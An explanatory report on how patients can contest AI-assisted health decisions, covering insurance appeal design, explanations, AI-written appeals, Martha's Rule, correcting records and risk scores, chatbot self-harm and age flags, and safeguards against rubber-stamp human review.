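Health records can be out of date, biased training data can lead to discrimination, and even an accurate system will misdiagnose some people. The list includes how the work was divided between the doctor and the system because the doctor may have only approved the system's answer.

A hospital would always have to disclose that a clinician had used advice from an AI. Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be satisfied with their doctor's explanation, so the hospital would have to supply the rest of the 13 items only if the patient contested the diagnosis. Hospitals could still use complex models, because nobody would need to trace the models' calculations, but they would have to pay to gather the information and train staff to explain it.

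An insurance denial calls for more. Ploug and Holm wrote about diagnosis, where the decision is supposed to serve the patient, and they accept that stronger requirements may be reasonable where interests conflict. An insurer deciding whether to pay for another week of care has such a conflict. Patients also lose time if they have to ask for basic facts, so the insurer should put these in the first notice, on one page if possible:

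- the decision, the date it takes effect and the exact criterion;
- the software's result and what a human did with it;
- the facts the software used, with the date of each;
- how to appeal by telephone, the deadline, and whether care continues in the meantime.

The dated list of facts is probably the most useful item. If Mrs Dunn's list stops on the day she arrived, her daughter can see that the fall is missing. Details of training data and bias tests can be left out until someone asks for them, because an adviser is more likely to use them than a patient in bed. They would also make the letter longer, and confusing letters already discourage appeals, according to Stanford Law School's *When AI Algorithms Decide Whether Your Insurance Will Cover Your Care*.

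### Why explaining the result is not enough

Developers often explain a result with a counterfactual, a statement of how different inputs would have changed it. Mrs Dunn's insurer might write that the software would have predicted 21 days if she had needed two people to help her stand when she arrived. That explanation is easy to understand, but she wouldn't learn from it that the software never received the note about her fall.

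Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, show that this weakness is general. Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so an organisation can send only those that reveal no mistake. Data errors are especially hard to find this way because they tend to be random, so no method of choosing a counterfactual will reliably point to them. For these errors, Huang and Grote recommend the simpler approach of showing people their record and asking whether it is correct and up to date.

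Even a relevant counterfactual may be no use to someone without medical knowledge. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan has a high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that his risk would not be high if he were not vegan. The model has learned a real pattern, since vegan diets often contain less iron, but the pattern does not apply to this man because he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. To use the explanation, he would have to know how diet, iron, anaemia and his disorder are connected.

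Huang and Grote suggest letting claimants ask the model a limited number of "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows the field and the system. The limit protects privacy, because someone who could ask unlimited questions might reconstruct the model or infer sensitive information from its answers. Their analysis assumes that a machine decided alone. If a doctor had the final say, the claimant also needs to know how the doctor used the software's result.

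Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, reach a similar conclusion mathematically. Suppose an explanation shows that, for patients like Mrs Dunn, being able to walk further makes the software predict a longer stay. If walking further actually goes with a shorter stay, the software must be wrong about some patients who resemble her, but it may still be right about her. Most predictive models make some errors, so showing that this one does is weak evidence for changing a particular decision.

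Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify a reversal by the organisation's own standards:

- **Incorrect inputs:** the software had a wrong fact, and the correct one would change the result.
- **Overruling evidence:** the software did not consider a fact that would change the decision.
- **Predictive multiplicity:** equally good models disagree about this person.

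Mrs Dunn's fall is overruling evidence. The software's facts were correct when she arrived, but it made no use of what happened later.

Predictive multiplicity means that equally good models disagree about the same person. Suppose an insurer could have used any of ten such models, and six predict that Mrs Dunn will be ready to leave by day 14 while four predict that she will not. If the six are right, a model picked at random had a 40% chance of being wrong about her, and if the four are right, it had a 60% chance. The chance of error was therefore at least 40%, unless the insurer had a good reason to prefer the model it chose. But a six-to-four split is no reason to believe the four, so it seems a better reason to review the case than to reverse the decision. The reviewer could sensibly set the prediction aside and decide on the medical record.

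Freiesleben and colleagues also prove that considering more evidence never increases the expected number of wrong decisions if the predictions are the best possible given the available evidence. Human reviewers fall short of that ideal, so the proof supports letting claimants submit new facts but doesn't guarantee that reviewers will use them well.

### Filing: how much evidence to ask for

The evidence needed to start a review should be much weaker than the evidence needed to win. Huang and Grote call these the "triggering standard" and the "overturn standard". To trigger a review, a claimant needs to show only a serious possibility of error.

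It should take less evidence to get a review than to reverse a denial, because skipping a needed review can do more harm than holding an unneeded one. Suppose a review costs $200, and leaving a wrong denial in place does $5,000 worth of harm. If the review would catch the error, it is worth holding whenever the chance of error is above 4%. A 4% chance of error is not enough to justify a reversal, for which the reviewer should find it more likely than not that the patient meets the criterion.

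The claimant should not have to prove her case before anyone has opened the file, because the organisation and the care facility hold most of the documents. One sentence from Mrs Dunn's daughter, such as "she fell on Monday and can't get out of a chair", should be enough to start a review. This will let in some weak appeals, but a reviewer can deal with many of them quickly, for instance when the earlier decision already took account of the fact the claimant mentions.

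Some people are too ill to write even that sentence. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *How AI Helped a Woman Overcome Health Insurance Company Gridlock* lists feeling too unwell among the reasons patients do not appeal. Insurers should accept appeals by telephone, and from a relative, doctor or care facility acting with the patient's agreement. Because the facility has a financial interest in a longer stay, the insurer should check what it reports, but should not refuse the appeal for that reason. A case worker of the kind Huang and Grote propose could help people who have nobody else.

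### AI-written appeals and automated replies

Patients can now use software to write their appeals. In *How patients are using AI to fight back against denied insurance claims*, an interview by Rogin, Mufson and Immell, law professor Jennifer Oliva explained that the patient supplies the relevant documents, usually pays $40 or $50, and receives an appeal to submit. Fight Health Insurance, however, is free for individuals and charges medical practices, health systems and drugmakers' patient access teams for a professional version, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2025).

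Claimable says over 80% of its appeals succeed, most within ten days, and Counterforce Health puts its own rate at roughly 70 to 75%, according to IntuitionLabs, itself a technology vendor. Both figures are marketing claims that no independent researcher appears to have checked.

Even if the figures are accurate, they don't show that the letters caused the appeals to succeed. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse most appealed denials anyway, while marketplace insurers uphold most of theirs, so a company's success rate depends heavily on which patients use it. Healthcare Dive describes a study of about 51,000 New York cases in which success also varied widely by treatment, diagnosis and insurer, and more than 78% of appealed home healthcare denials were overturned.

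Single success stories have the same weakness. In iHeart's *AI Helps Woman Win Appeal Over Health Insurance Denial* (2025), Joani Reisen lost two appeals for an ADHD medicine she had taken for more than a decade, then won after sending Pennsylvania's insurance regulator an 11-page letter from Counterforce. The letter may have helped, but so might taking the dispute outside the insurer.

*Decreasing Administrative Effort Related to Non-Approval of Image-guidED Procedures* (McCarthy, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2026) tested whether appeal letters written by four language models for a simulated patient were accurate and usable. This kind of experiment cannot show whether real insurers would change their decisions. Researchers could find out by randomly offering patients with denials either an AI-written letter or ordinary help, then comparing how many in each group appealed and won.

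A patient should check every fact in such a letter before sending it. Claimable says in *Revealed* that it compares content across several databases to prevent invented material and lets users review the letter. But a database cannot confirm personal details, such as whether Mrs Dunn fell on a Monday.

Nobody seems to have measured how many extra appeals these tools produce. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 denials in 2024. If AI doubled that number and each extra appeal took 30 minutes, reviewers would need about 235,000 more hours a year, or roughly 130 full-time jobs across the programme. If each took two hours, that would be about 520 jobs. Marketplace insurers could face a steeper rise, because patients there appeal only about 0.3% of denials. If the rate rose to 3%, those insurers would have ten times as many appeals to answer.

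Insurers may respond with their own software. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries describe technology for requesting prior authorization, approving or denying the request, appealing a denial, and reviewing the appeal. The newsletter acknowledges that a patent filing doesn't show that a company uses the technology. Oliva also fears that insurers could use AI to identify patients who are unlikely to appeal, or to live long enough to complete an appeal, though she didn't present this as a documented practice.

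If software both writes and answers appeals, the letters could grow longer without anyone checking the disputed fact. An appeal form should therefore begin with the question "What did we get wrong or leave out?" A human reviewer would then know what to check first, even if the patient attached an 11-page letter.

### Waiting: deadlines and continued care

Deadlines should depend on how soon a delay will do harm that money cannot repair. Nick van Terheyden had already had his vitamin D test when he disputed Cigna's refusal to pay, so another month's wait would have done him little harm. Mrs Dunn needs ten more days of therapy, and a month's wait would make her appeal almost pointless.

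According to IntuitionLabs, a federal rule gives the American insurers it covers 72 hours to make a first decision on urgent prior authorization requests and seven days on ordinary ones. Appeals elsewhere can take far longer. An internal review in Australian aged care can take up to 90 days, and Britain's draft guidance on automated decisions allows at least a month for an appeal.

A limit of 72 hours, including weekends, seems reasonable for urgent appeals. The insurer has to pay reviewers to work weekends, and patients may be harmed if a rushed reviewer misses something. A longer limit for ordinary appeals gives both sides time to collect records, and does little harm to the patient as long as she isn't waiting for care or struggling with a bill. The treating clinician should normally decide whether a case is urgent, since the insurer gains from calling it ordinary. The insurer can later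 check whether a clinician labels every case urgent.

Even three days without therapy can set back an 82-year-old who is learning to stand again. The insurer can prevent this by continuing to pay until the appeal ends. Whether it does so determines who loses if the first decision, or the appeal, turns out to be wrong.

| Arrangement during the appeal | If the patient wins | If the patient loses |
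|---|---|---|
| Cover stops | She has missed care or had to pay for it first | The insurer pays nothing extra |
| Cover continues at the insurer's expense | She has no gap in care | The insurer pays for the extra days |
| Cover continues, but she must repay if she loses | She has no gap in care | She owes the cost of the extra days |

Continuing cover during an appeal does more good than stopping it if *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, where *p* is the chance that the patient is entitled to the care, *H* is the harm from a day without it, and *C* is the cost of providing a day. If *p* is 81%, like the share of Medicare Advantage appeals that succeed, the harm from a missed day has to be more than about a quarter of the day's cost. If *p* is 10%, it has to be more than nine times the cost. Reversal rates are only a rough guide to *p*, for the same reasons that they are a poor measure of error,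 but the calculation favours continued cover in programmes where most appeals succeed.

The insurer should normally bear the cost of continued cover during an appeal. If patients had to repay it when they lost, those sure of winning would still be protected, but those who could not risk the bill would be deterred from appealing. The main objection is that people might appeal just to gain a few free days, but fast decisions limit that problem. If cover costs $500 a day, a three-day appeal would cost the insurer $1,500 and a 30-day appeal $15,000. Paying during the appeal therefore gives the insurer a reason to decide quickly, whereas an insurer that stops paying saves more the longer the appeal lasts.

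Continued cover cannot help someone waiting for a first operation, because she has no care to continue and the insurer cannot take an operation back if she loses. She needs a fast decision instead. A long-standing prescription like Reisen's is easier to protect, since the insurer could pay for refills during the appeal and stop later.

### Hearing and reasons

Some appeals do not need a hearing. If the dispute is about a billing code, a telephone call would add delay and probably no useful evidence. Talking to the claimant is more useful when the dispute is about what they can do from day to day. British disability tribunals, for example, often reverse decisions because of what claimants tell them in person.

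The reviewer should ask questions, because claimants often don't know which facts matter. Huang and Grote compare claimants to a patient with unexplained headaches, who knows her own life better than anyone but cannot tell which parts are relevant until a doctor asks. Mrs Dunn's daughter may not think to mention the change of tablets unless the reviewer asks what else happened that week. The claimant should see the file before the call and be able to bring someone. If the claimant is too tired to take part, the reviewer should decide on the documents and not hold her absence against her.

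The reviewer's written decision should set out the criterion, the facts she accepted, her answer to the claimant's main point and how much weight she gave the software. If she upholds the denial, she should also state what new evidence would change her mind, which is one of Ploug and Holm's 13 items. A letter that says only "a clinician has reviewed your case" gives the claimant nothing to answer at the next stage.

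### Escalation

In many schemes the claimant has to start each new stage herself. Reisen kept going after two defeats, but a sicker patient might have given up. In Medicare Advantage, a denial that the insurer upholds goes to the next stage automatically. Doing this for every small bill would be expensive, but it makes sense whenever ongoing or urgent care is at stake. In other cases, the claimant should be able to escalate by replying "yes" to the decision letter, and the organisation should send on the whole file so she does not have to assemble it again.

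An appeal process also needs a rule for missed deadlines. In Australian aged care, the original decision stands if the reviewer does not answer in time, so the department's delay counts against the person who appealed. Granting every overdue appeal would strongly encourage organisations to answer on time, but some claims without merit would succeed. Sending overdue cases to the external reviewer, while any existing care continues, would avoid both problems if that reviewer has enough staff.

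### Remedies, for the claimant and for others

An Australian immigration case shows what can go wrong after an automated decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) describes the case of Mr D, who had successfully challenged the refusal of a protection visa. One division of a tribunal had sent his application back to the Department of Home Affairs for a new decision. Another division later ruled that it had no jurisdiction because the first had already dealt with his case. The department recorded that ruling but not the reason for it, and its system automatically cancelled the bridging visa that let him stay and work while he waited.

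His lawyer sent the department the tribunal's decision. Officials then had enough information to see that the cancellation was unlawful, but they did not check it. They told him to apply for a new visa, rejected two applications and asked him to stop making fresh complaints. His employer suspended him, and his family had no income for more than two months before the department granted his third application. The department did not explain what had gone wrong or apologise.

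The Ombudsman concluded that agencies must be willing to check an automated result when there is "a serious question about it", which is close to Huang and Grote's triggering standard. Mr D's lawyer met that standard by sending one document. Officials should have compared it with their record and cancelled the wrong decision themselves, but they made Mr D start again.

The department accepted all six of the Ombudsman's recommendations, including apologies for the cancellation and the rejected applications. The Ombudsman also criticised the department for expecting Mr D to find the government's compensation scheme on a website. An agency that knows its mistake has cost someone his income should tell him how to claim compensation. A health insurer in the same position should go further and refund, without waiting for a claim, any care the patient paid for, since it can work out the amount from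 the bills.

The six recommendations don't include a search for other people who lost visas in the same way. The department agreed to review how it records tribunal decisions, but that protects only future applicants. It also has a duty to search for past cases, because if an incomplete entry made the software cancel Mr D's visa, the same kind of entry could have made it cancel someone else's. That person may not have had a lawyer. Once an organisation knows the cause of an error, it can often find the other people affected far more easily than they can discover the error themselves.

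The cause of an error should determine how widely to search for other people it affected. A typing mistake in one record may have affected nobody else, but a missing data feed could have affected everyone whose case relied on it, and a faulty version of the software could have affected everyone it assessed. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that American agencies keep a dossier on each AI system they use, covering its purpose, testing, monitoring and versions. Such a record would help an agency find the people a faulty version had assessed.

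If the rule is wrong, reopening old cases is not enough, because the rule will keep producing wrong decisions. Abiri argues for remedies that correct both outcomes and rules. A reviewer can rarely change a rule, but she can report the problem to someone who can. Claimants can also act together, and a group can show a pattern that no single claimant could see. The 14 experts interviewed for *Two Means to an End Goal* (Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) distinguished individual from collective challenges.

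### Mrs Dunn's appeal, with dates

Suppose Mrs Dunn arrived at the rehabilitation facility on Thursday 5 March, and her insurer followed this procedure.

| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 18 March, morning | Notice | The insurer tells her that cover ends that day, that software predicted 14 days, and that the software's latest information dates from 5 March |
| Wednesday 18 March, 4 p.m. | Filing | Her daughter telephones to report the fall on 16 March; the facility's doctor confirms that the case is urgent |
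| From Thursday 19 March | Protection | The insurer keeps paying for her stay and therapy |
| Friday 20 March, morning | Hearing | A reviewer speaks to Mrs Dunn, her daughter and the physiotherapist for 20 minutes |
| Friday 20 March, 3 p.m. | Decision | The reviewer grants five of the ten extra days |
| Friday 20 March, 4 p.m. | Escalation | The insurer automatically sends the file to an external reviewer |
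| Monday 23 March | External decision | The external reviewer grants all ten days, to 28 March |
| Tuesday 24 March | Remedy | The insurer apologises and corrects its record |
| 25 March to 30 April | Like cases | The insurer searches for other patients with the same problem |

The daughter's telephone call meets the triggering standard, because the fall could change the result and the software has no information about it. The call doesn't meet the overturn standard, but the physiotherapist's note of 17 March does, with its request for ten more days of daily therapy.

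The internal reviewer accepts the note but thinks a therapist could visit Mrs Dunn at home from 24 March. She puts that reason in her decision, so the external reviewer knows what to examine. He sees that Mrs Dunn lives alone and would have nobody to help her stand between visits. He finds that she still needs care in the facility and grants the other five days.

Because the insurer kept paying, she has missed no therapy and has no bill. If it had stopped paying on 18 March and the facility had charged her $500 a day, she would have owed $2,500 by the time she won on 23 March. The insurer would have had to refund whatever she had paid and pay the rest of the bill. If she had gone home instead, it would have had to offer her a new place, and perhaps more than ten days of therapy to make up for the gap.

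The insurer also finds that nobody updates the software's predictions after a patient arrives. On 25 March, staff stop using these old predictions to end cover and start searching the past year's records for patients who lost cover on the predicted day despite a recorded setback. They find 60. By 30 April, human reviewers have read all 60 files and concluded that 22 of the patients should have had more care.

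The insurer writes to those 22 patients or their families, explains the error and refunds what they paid for care it should have covered. Those who still need therapy get a new assessment. Some of the others went home too early and have since recovered as much as they will, and the insurer can offer them only a refund and an apology.

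## What can people do where no formal appeal exists?

Mrs Dunn's appeal began with a letter announcing a decision, but many AI health assessments never produce such a letter. Triage software may place a patient low in the queue, a risk score may stay in a patient's record for years, and an AI-written note may misreport what the patient told the doctor. A chatbot may infer that its user is suicidal or under 18. In each case, the person may have no decision to appeal and no body to hear the appeal.

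The person can still ask another clinician to look again, ask whoever keeps the record to correct it, or complain to the company.

### What patients want when an AI reading seems wrong

*Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Richardson, Smith and colleagues, 2021) reports on 15 focus groups with 87 American patients. Participants wanted to be able to dispute and correct AI recommendations they thought were wrong. They also expected their doctors to catch the software's mistakes, and most felt strongly that an algorithm should not act on its own in a clinic. The groups met in 2019 and early 2020, and no participant reported any experience of AI affecting their care. Nearly half had worked in healthcare or health science, so other patients may think differently.

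*Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence* reports a more recent survey of 1,534 breast clinic patients about AI in breast imaging. It found that 66.1% would prefer a radiologist's review even if the AI were shown to be more accurate, but 61% accepted having both a radiologist and an AI tool read their mammogram.

Patients don't always side with the human, however. In an online experiment reported in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, participants imagined getting CT scan results and chose between another scan in six months and immediate further tests. When the radiologist judged the results less concerning than the AI did, 47.9% followed the radiologist's recommendation. That share was about 63% when the two agreed or no AI was involved, and 64.5% when the radiologist judged the results more concerning than the AI did.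 Many people apparently want a warning investigated whether it comes from a doctor or a machine.

These studies record what people say or choose in imagined situations. *Guiding Policymakers Toward Better AI Ethics Integration in Healthcare Regulation* (Nord-Bronzyk, Ng and colleagues, 2026) concludes that there is too little evidence about what patients with different conditions and backgrounds want from AI in their care. It also warns that recruiting through advocacy groups tends to bring in people who already understand the health system well. These people are probably also the most able to dispute a result.

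### Second opinions

A second opinion is an assessment by another clinician after a patient has received a diagnosis or treatment plan. Patients in England have no legal right to one, though doctors rarely refuse to arrange it.

Data protection law may not help. For *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*, Redrup Hill, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) held workshops with 31 developers, clinicians, lawyers and patient representatives about software that examines cells from the gullet for early signs of cancer. They left open whether the software's report is a "decision" under the UK GDPR. If it isn't, the right to human intervention does not apply. The right to an explanation in the EU's AI Act also excludes most medical devices.

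In *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, Ploug and Holm (2023) argue that patients should have a right to a second opinion whenever AI supports their diagnosis or treatment planning. They add that another, independent AI system could sometimes provide this opinion. Using a second system could be quick and cheap, but two systems trained on similar scans may make the same mistake, and many patients would not accept the answer.

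A second doctor may be influenced by the first report. In Elmore and colleagues' trial, pathologists moved towards a previous diagnosis when they could see it. A patient who doubts an AI reading can ask the second doctor to examine the scan and write down an opinion before reading the first report. It is still worth asking even though the doctor may refuse or may already have seen the report.

If the second doctor disagrees with the software, the software wasn't necessarily wrong. The pathologists in Redrup Hill and colleagues' workshops distinguished discrepancies, which are differences of professional opinion and quite common, from errors, which fall below the expected standard. The patient may need another test to find out whether the disagreement reflects a discrepancy or an error.

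### Martha's Rule: an urgent review that patients can trigger

A second opinion can take weeks, which is too slow for a hospital patient whose condition is worsening. Martha Mills, 13, died of sepsis in an English hospital in 2021 after her family had repeatedly told staff that she was getting worse. A coroner found in 2022 that she would probably have survived if doctors had moved her to intensive care earlier.

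England's health service responded with Martha's Rule, which does not depend on AI. According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule*, staff must ask patients at least daily whether they feel better or worse and act on the answers. Patients, families and staff can also call a dedicated number if they think a patient is deteriorating and the ward team is not responding. A different team then carries out a rapid review.

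*Martha’s Rule Expands Into Maternity Services And A&E* (2026), a guide by the law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper, says the reviewer should be a suitably skilled clinician from outside the patient's care team and should explain the outcome to the caller. The caller does not have to diagnose the problem or prove that anything is wrong, which is a very low triggering standard in Huang and Grote's terms. But a call does not entitle the patient to any particular test or treatment, and NHS England says the review is not a second opinion.

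The latest figures run from September 2024 to July 2026.

| Calls | Number | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| All calls | 19,177 | 100% |
| Related to acute deterioration | 5,660 | 30% |
| Led to a transfer to intensive, enhanced or specialist care | 749 | 4% |
| Led to another change in treatment | 2,683 | 14% |

Families and carers made 72% of the calls. About six in ten of the deterioration calls led to a transfer or another change in treatment. By May 2026, 4,208 of the remaining calls had led staff to deal with clinical concerns such as delayed medication or tests, and 4,107 had helped with communication or discharge planning.

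Hospitals also use a simple scoring rule to find patients who are deteriorating, an early warning score calculated from measurements such as heart rate and temperature. From June 2025 to May 2026, 82% of the deterioration calls concerned patients whose score would not have triggered escalation. Of those calls, 14% led to a transfer and 55% to another change in treatment. Families had evidently noticed things the score did not measure, much like the broken leg in Meehl's example.

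When the score triggers escalation, staff usually respond and the family has no reason to call, so the calls come mostly from cases where the score stayed low. The 82% figure therefore does not mean that the score misses 82% of deteriorating patients.

The figures also don't show how many patients would have died or come to harm without a call. The ward team might have noticed some of the problems a few hours later, and NHS England publishes the data as management information with no comparison group. A planned national evaluation will study outcomes, staffing and how the scheme works in practice.

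The workload has been manageable so far. NHS England's *NHS to expand ‘life-saving’ Martha’s Rule to all A&Es* (2026) reports a record 1,678 calls in July 2026 across the scheme's 221 sites, or fewer than eight per site. A pilot in seven trusts' emergency departments received 69 calls between September 2025 and March 2026 and needed no additional clinical staff. All emergency departments are due to have the scheme by March 2028.

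Demand may be low partly because many people have never heard of the scheme. Only 32% of 2,047 people surveyed in September 2025 knew about it, according to NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026). People with more education were four times as likely to know about it. An interim evaluation at three hospitals found that isolated patients, older adults, and people with cognitive impairments or language difficulties faced barriers to using it. It also found that hospitals needed to tell callers more clearly how they had responded.

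Staff can call too, and in the first 18 months 61% of their 1,781 calls identified acute deterioration. The published totals imply a rate of about 28% for calls from patients and families. Staff are better at recognising deterioration, but patients and families made far more calls, so they accounted for most of the cases found.

A hospital that uses triage software could adopt the same arrangement. Suppose the software ranks a man with stomach pain as low priority, and his wife sees him turn grey and confused in the waiting room. She should be able to call a clinician to examine him, whatever the software's ranking. Checking only that staff had entered his first measurements correctly would not help, because his condition has since changed. The hospital should also record the software's ranking for each call, so it can see which patients the software tends to rank too low.

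### Correcting a record, and why that may not correct a score

Some patients in Richardson and colleagues' focus groups had found errors in their records, including procedures they had never had. AI-written notes are a new source of such errors. If a patient says she stopped taking a tablet in May and the software writes that she takes it daily, a later doctor may prescribe a drug that is dangerous to combine with it.

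People can use the law to challenge factual errors in their health records. European and British data protection law lets them have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed. Under HIPAA, the American health privacy law, a patient can ask a provider or insurer to amend a record, and the provider or insurer normally has 60 days to respond. If it refuses, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, which must be included with any future disclosure of the disputed information. It helps for a patient to read an AI-written note soon after the appointment, while she and the doctor still remember what she said.

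Opinions are harder to correct. An American provider may refuse to amend a record that is accurate and complete. Britain's data protection regulator advises that a record of a doctor's opinion isn't inaccurate just because the patient disagrees or the diagnosis later proves wrong. If one doctor diagnosed asthma in March and another found heart disease in June, the record should show both, because the first diagnosis explains the earlier treatment.

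By the same reasoning, if software calculated a risk score of 650 and the record says 650, the record is accurate even if the patient is at very little risk. If the software's inputs were also correct, she may get at most a clinician's note beside the score explaining why it is misleading in her case.

Opioid risk scores in the United States show how much this matters. States keep databases of prescriptions for controlled drugs, and many doctors and pharmacists see those data through NarxCare, a commercial product. It turns a patient's prescription history into scores of up to 999, which rise with signs such as multiple prescribers, multiple pharmacies and overlapping prescriptions. The purpose is reasonable, since some people collect dangerous quantities of opioids from different doctors. But a patient can have a similar history because her surgeon, cancer specialist and family doctor each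 prescribe for her.

In 2021 the journalist Maia Szalavitz described one such patient in *Wired*. A woman with endometriosis, a painful disease involving tissue similar to the womb's lining, lost her pain treatment in hospital, and her gynaecologist's practice then dropped her, citing a NarxCare report. She eventually worked out that the likely cause was the controlled drugs vets had prescribed for her sick dogs, because the database lists an animal's prescriptions under its owner's name.

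In a case like hers, every entry could be correct. She could ask a pharmacy to fix a report of a prescription she never received, but not to delete one it filled for her dog. A doctor could clear up the matter in minutes by opening the list behind the score and asking about the vets.

NarxCare's maker says that clinicians should not rely on the scores alone, so a doctor is free to disregard them. But a doctor worried about overprescribing may find it safer to refuse to prescribe, for the same reasons that appeal reviewers may find it safer to agree with the machine. The patient can't use the insurance appeal routes, because the refusal is a clinical judgement rather than an insurer's denial. Seeing another doctor may make things worse, because if that doctor prescribes an opioid, it adds another prescriber to the patient's history.

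There is little public evidence on how patients fare when they dispute these scores, and it is mostly individual accounts. These show that the problem occurs, but not how many patients try to get a score changed or how many succeed. The law professor Jennifer Oliva argued in 2022 that the scores' inputs probably inflate the results for groups including women and racial minorities with complex painful conditions, which would mean the formula needs to change.

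### When a chatbot judges its user

Chatbots assess people who came to talk and may not know they are being assessed. Companies often revise these systems, so users should check the service's current help pages before relying on an older description.

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls that let a parent link their account to a teenager's ChatGPT account. If software detects possible signs of self-harm, a small team of specially trained people reviews the situation. If they see signs of acute distress, the company contacts the parents by email, text message and phone alert, unless the parents have opted out. OpenAI said it would share only what parents need to keep the teenager safe, and acknowledged it would sometimes raise a false alarm.

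This means a person checks the flag before a decision is made, which is more than many systems provide. But the announcement did not say how much of the conversation the reviewers read, how often they reject the software's flag, or how a teenager could object to an alert. Without the first two facts, nobody outside the company can tell whether the check is a rubber stamp.

The arrangements for adults were different. OpenAI said in August 2025 that human reviewers examined conversations in which users appeared to be planning to harm others, and that it might refer imminent threats to the police. It was not referring self-harm cases to the police at that time, out of respect for users' privacy. In December 2025, Anthropic described a lighter response, in which a banner points users of its chatbot Claude to sources of human support when software detects that they may be at risk of suicide or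 self-harm.

Mistaken age estimates are easier to correct, because the user can replace the estimate with better evidence and does not have to persuade a reviewer that the software reasoned badly. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active and patterns of use. An adult wrongly treated as a minor can restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company.

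That works because age is a fact that a document or a face scan can largely settle. But an adult has to give a company a picture of their face to correct a mistake they did not make. The software also only estimates age from the scan, so someone who looks young may need to show identity documents or speak to a person. Anthropic handles age differently because it requires users to be adults. It said in the same December 2025 statement that its software flags users who say they are under 18 for review, and that it disables accounts confirmed to belong to minors.

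People wrongly flagged as suicidal can't send in a document to prove that they are not, and false alarms about distress may be common even if the software is good. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. To use invented accuracy figures, suppose software catches 95% of those users and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 1,425 people correctly and 9,985 wrongly, so about seven in eight flags would be mistakes. Because so many flags could be wrong, a person should review each one before the company alerts anyone.

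### Reading enough without reading everything

Suppose the man whose mood-tracking app alerted his contact was only drafting a short story about someone who wants to die. A reviewer who sees only the flagged sentences will probably agree with the software. A reviewer who reads the previous month's messages will find the story's plot and characters, but will also read about his marriage and his drinking.

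Limits on irrelevant personal information cover any appeal file, but they are harder to apply here because the evidence is the conversation itself. A patient who disputes an insurance denial expects a doctor to read her notes, but someone who confides in a chatbot may not expect any person to read what he wrote. Fear of being read could stop him from mentioning suicidal thoughts. If that happened often, a review meant to protect people would drive some of them away from help.

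The company can limit the intrusion by having the reviewer start with the flagged message and a few on either side, and open more only if those don't settle the question. It should record what the reviewer opened and let the user see that record. Afterwards, the user can decide how much more to reveal. He might release the messages about his story and keep the rest private. This lets him choose favourable passages, so the reviewer should be free to say they are not enough.

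There may be no time to ask the person before taking an urgent step. Yu accepts that lengthy disclosure or choice can delay treatment in life-threatening emergencies, and argues for exceptions that depend on the risk. The exception should be no wider than the emergency requires. Showing a crisis line does little harm if the software is wrong, so it can happen immediately. Alerting a relative may reveal a secret, which can't be undone, and sending police to someone's home can be dangerous. A trained person should check the flag before either step, within minutes if necessary.

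The user should then get a human review, preferably within a day. A wrong flag can keep causing harm after the emergency has passed, for example if the app keeps conversations restricted or the contact still believes the user is in danger. Even if he had a right to human intervention under British law, the company could take a month to act, and by then his contact might have told the rest of the family.

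A quick review is also risky, because a person in danger may deny it. The reviewer should treat the person's explanation as evidence, not proof, and can lift a restriction while leaving the crisis line on the screen. If the flag was wrong, the company should remove it from the person's account and, if the person agrees, tell the contact it was a mistake. The company should also count these mistakes and publish the number, because people who have just had a private conversation exposed may be too embarrassed to complain.

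## What keeps human review from becoming a rubber stamp?

A company can promise that a person will look at every disputed denial or chatbot alert, but that person may simply sign off on the AI's output. Asking companies whether they check is a weak test because nearly all say they do. In a British survey cited by the ICO, only 2% of organisations using AI reported no oversight. Yu argues that a safeguard should be judged by whether it works under the conditions in which it must protect the patient. For human review, that means giving reviewers the right working conditions and then counting how many wrong decisions they catch.

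### The conditions for a real review

An outsider should be able to check each condition without relying on the organisation's description of itself.

| Condition | Failure it prevents | Rule an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to change the result | The reviewer sees an error and has to leave it | A reversal takes effect without a manager's approval |
| Independence from the first decision | Reviewers defend their own work or their boss's | The reviewer took no part in the decision and does not report to anyone who did |
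| Relevant expertise | A plausible reason passes for a good one | The reviewer has treated or assessed similar patients in the past five years |
| Enough time | Reviewers sign files they have not read | The daily caseload allows the time that careful reviewers needed in a trial |
| Pay and targets unrelated to the outcome | Reviewers or their employer gain from refusals | No bonus, quota or fee depends on how many denials stand |
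| Written reasons that address the claimant's points | A standard letter goes out in every case | The decision states the claimant's main point, answers it and cites the page |
| No penalty for disagreeing | Reviewers agree because it is safer | Upholding and reversing take the same steps, and appraisals ignore the reversal rate |

Much of this matches the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on what makes human involvement in automated decisions meaningful. The authority published its final guidance that July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. Nobody appears to have tested the seven conditions together, and the exact rules in the table, such as the five-year rule, are suggestions.

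A reviewer's formal authority to change a decision may be useless if they don't know how to make the change. In the Dutch draft's example, a manager receives an automatic alert about an underperforming employee and sees at once that it names the wrong person. He can't correct it because nobody told him how to change an entry in the system. An insurer could prevent this by having each new reviewer reverse a practice case in the real software before handling an appeal.

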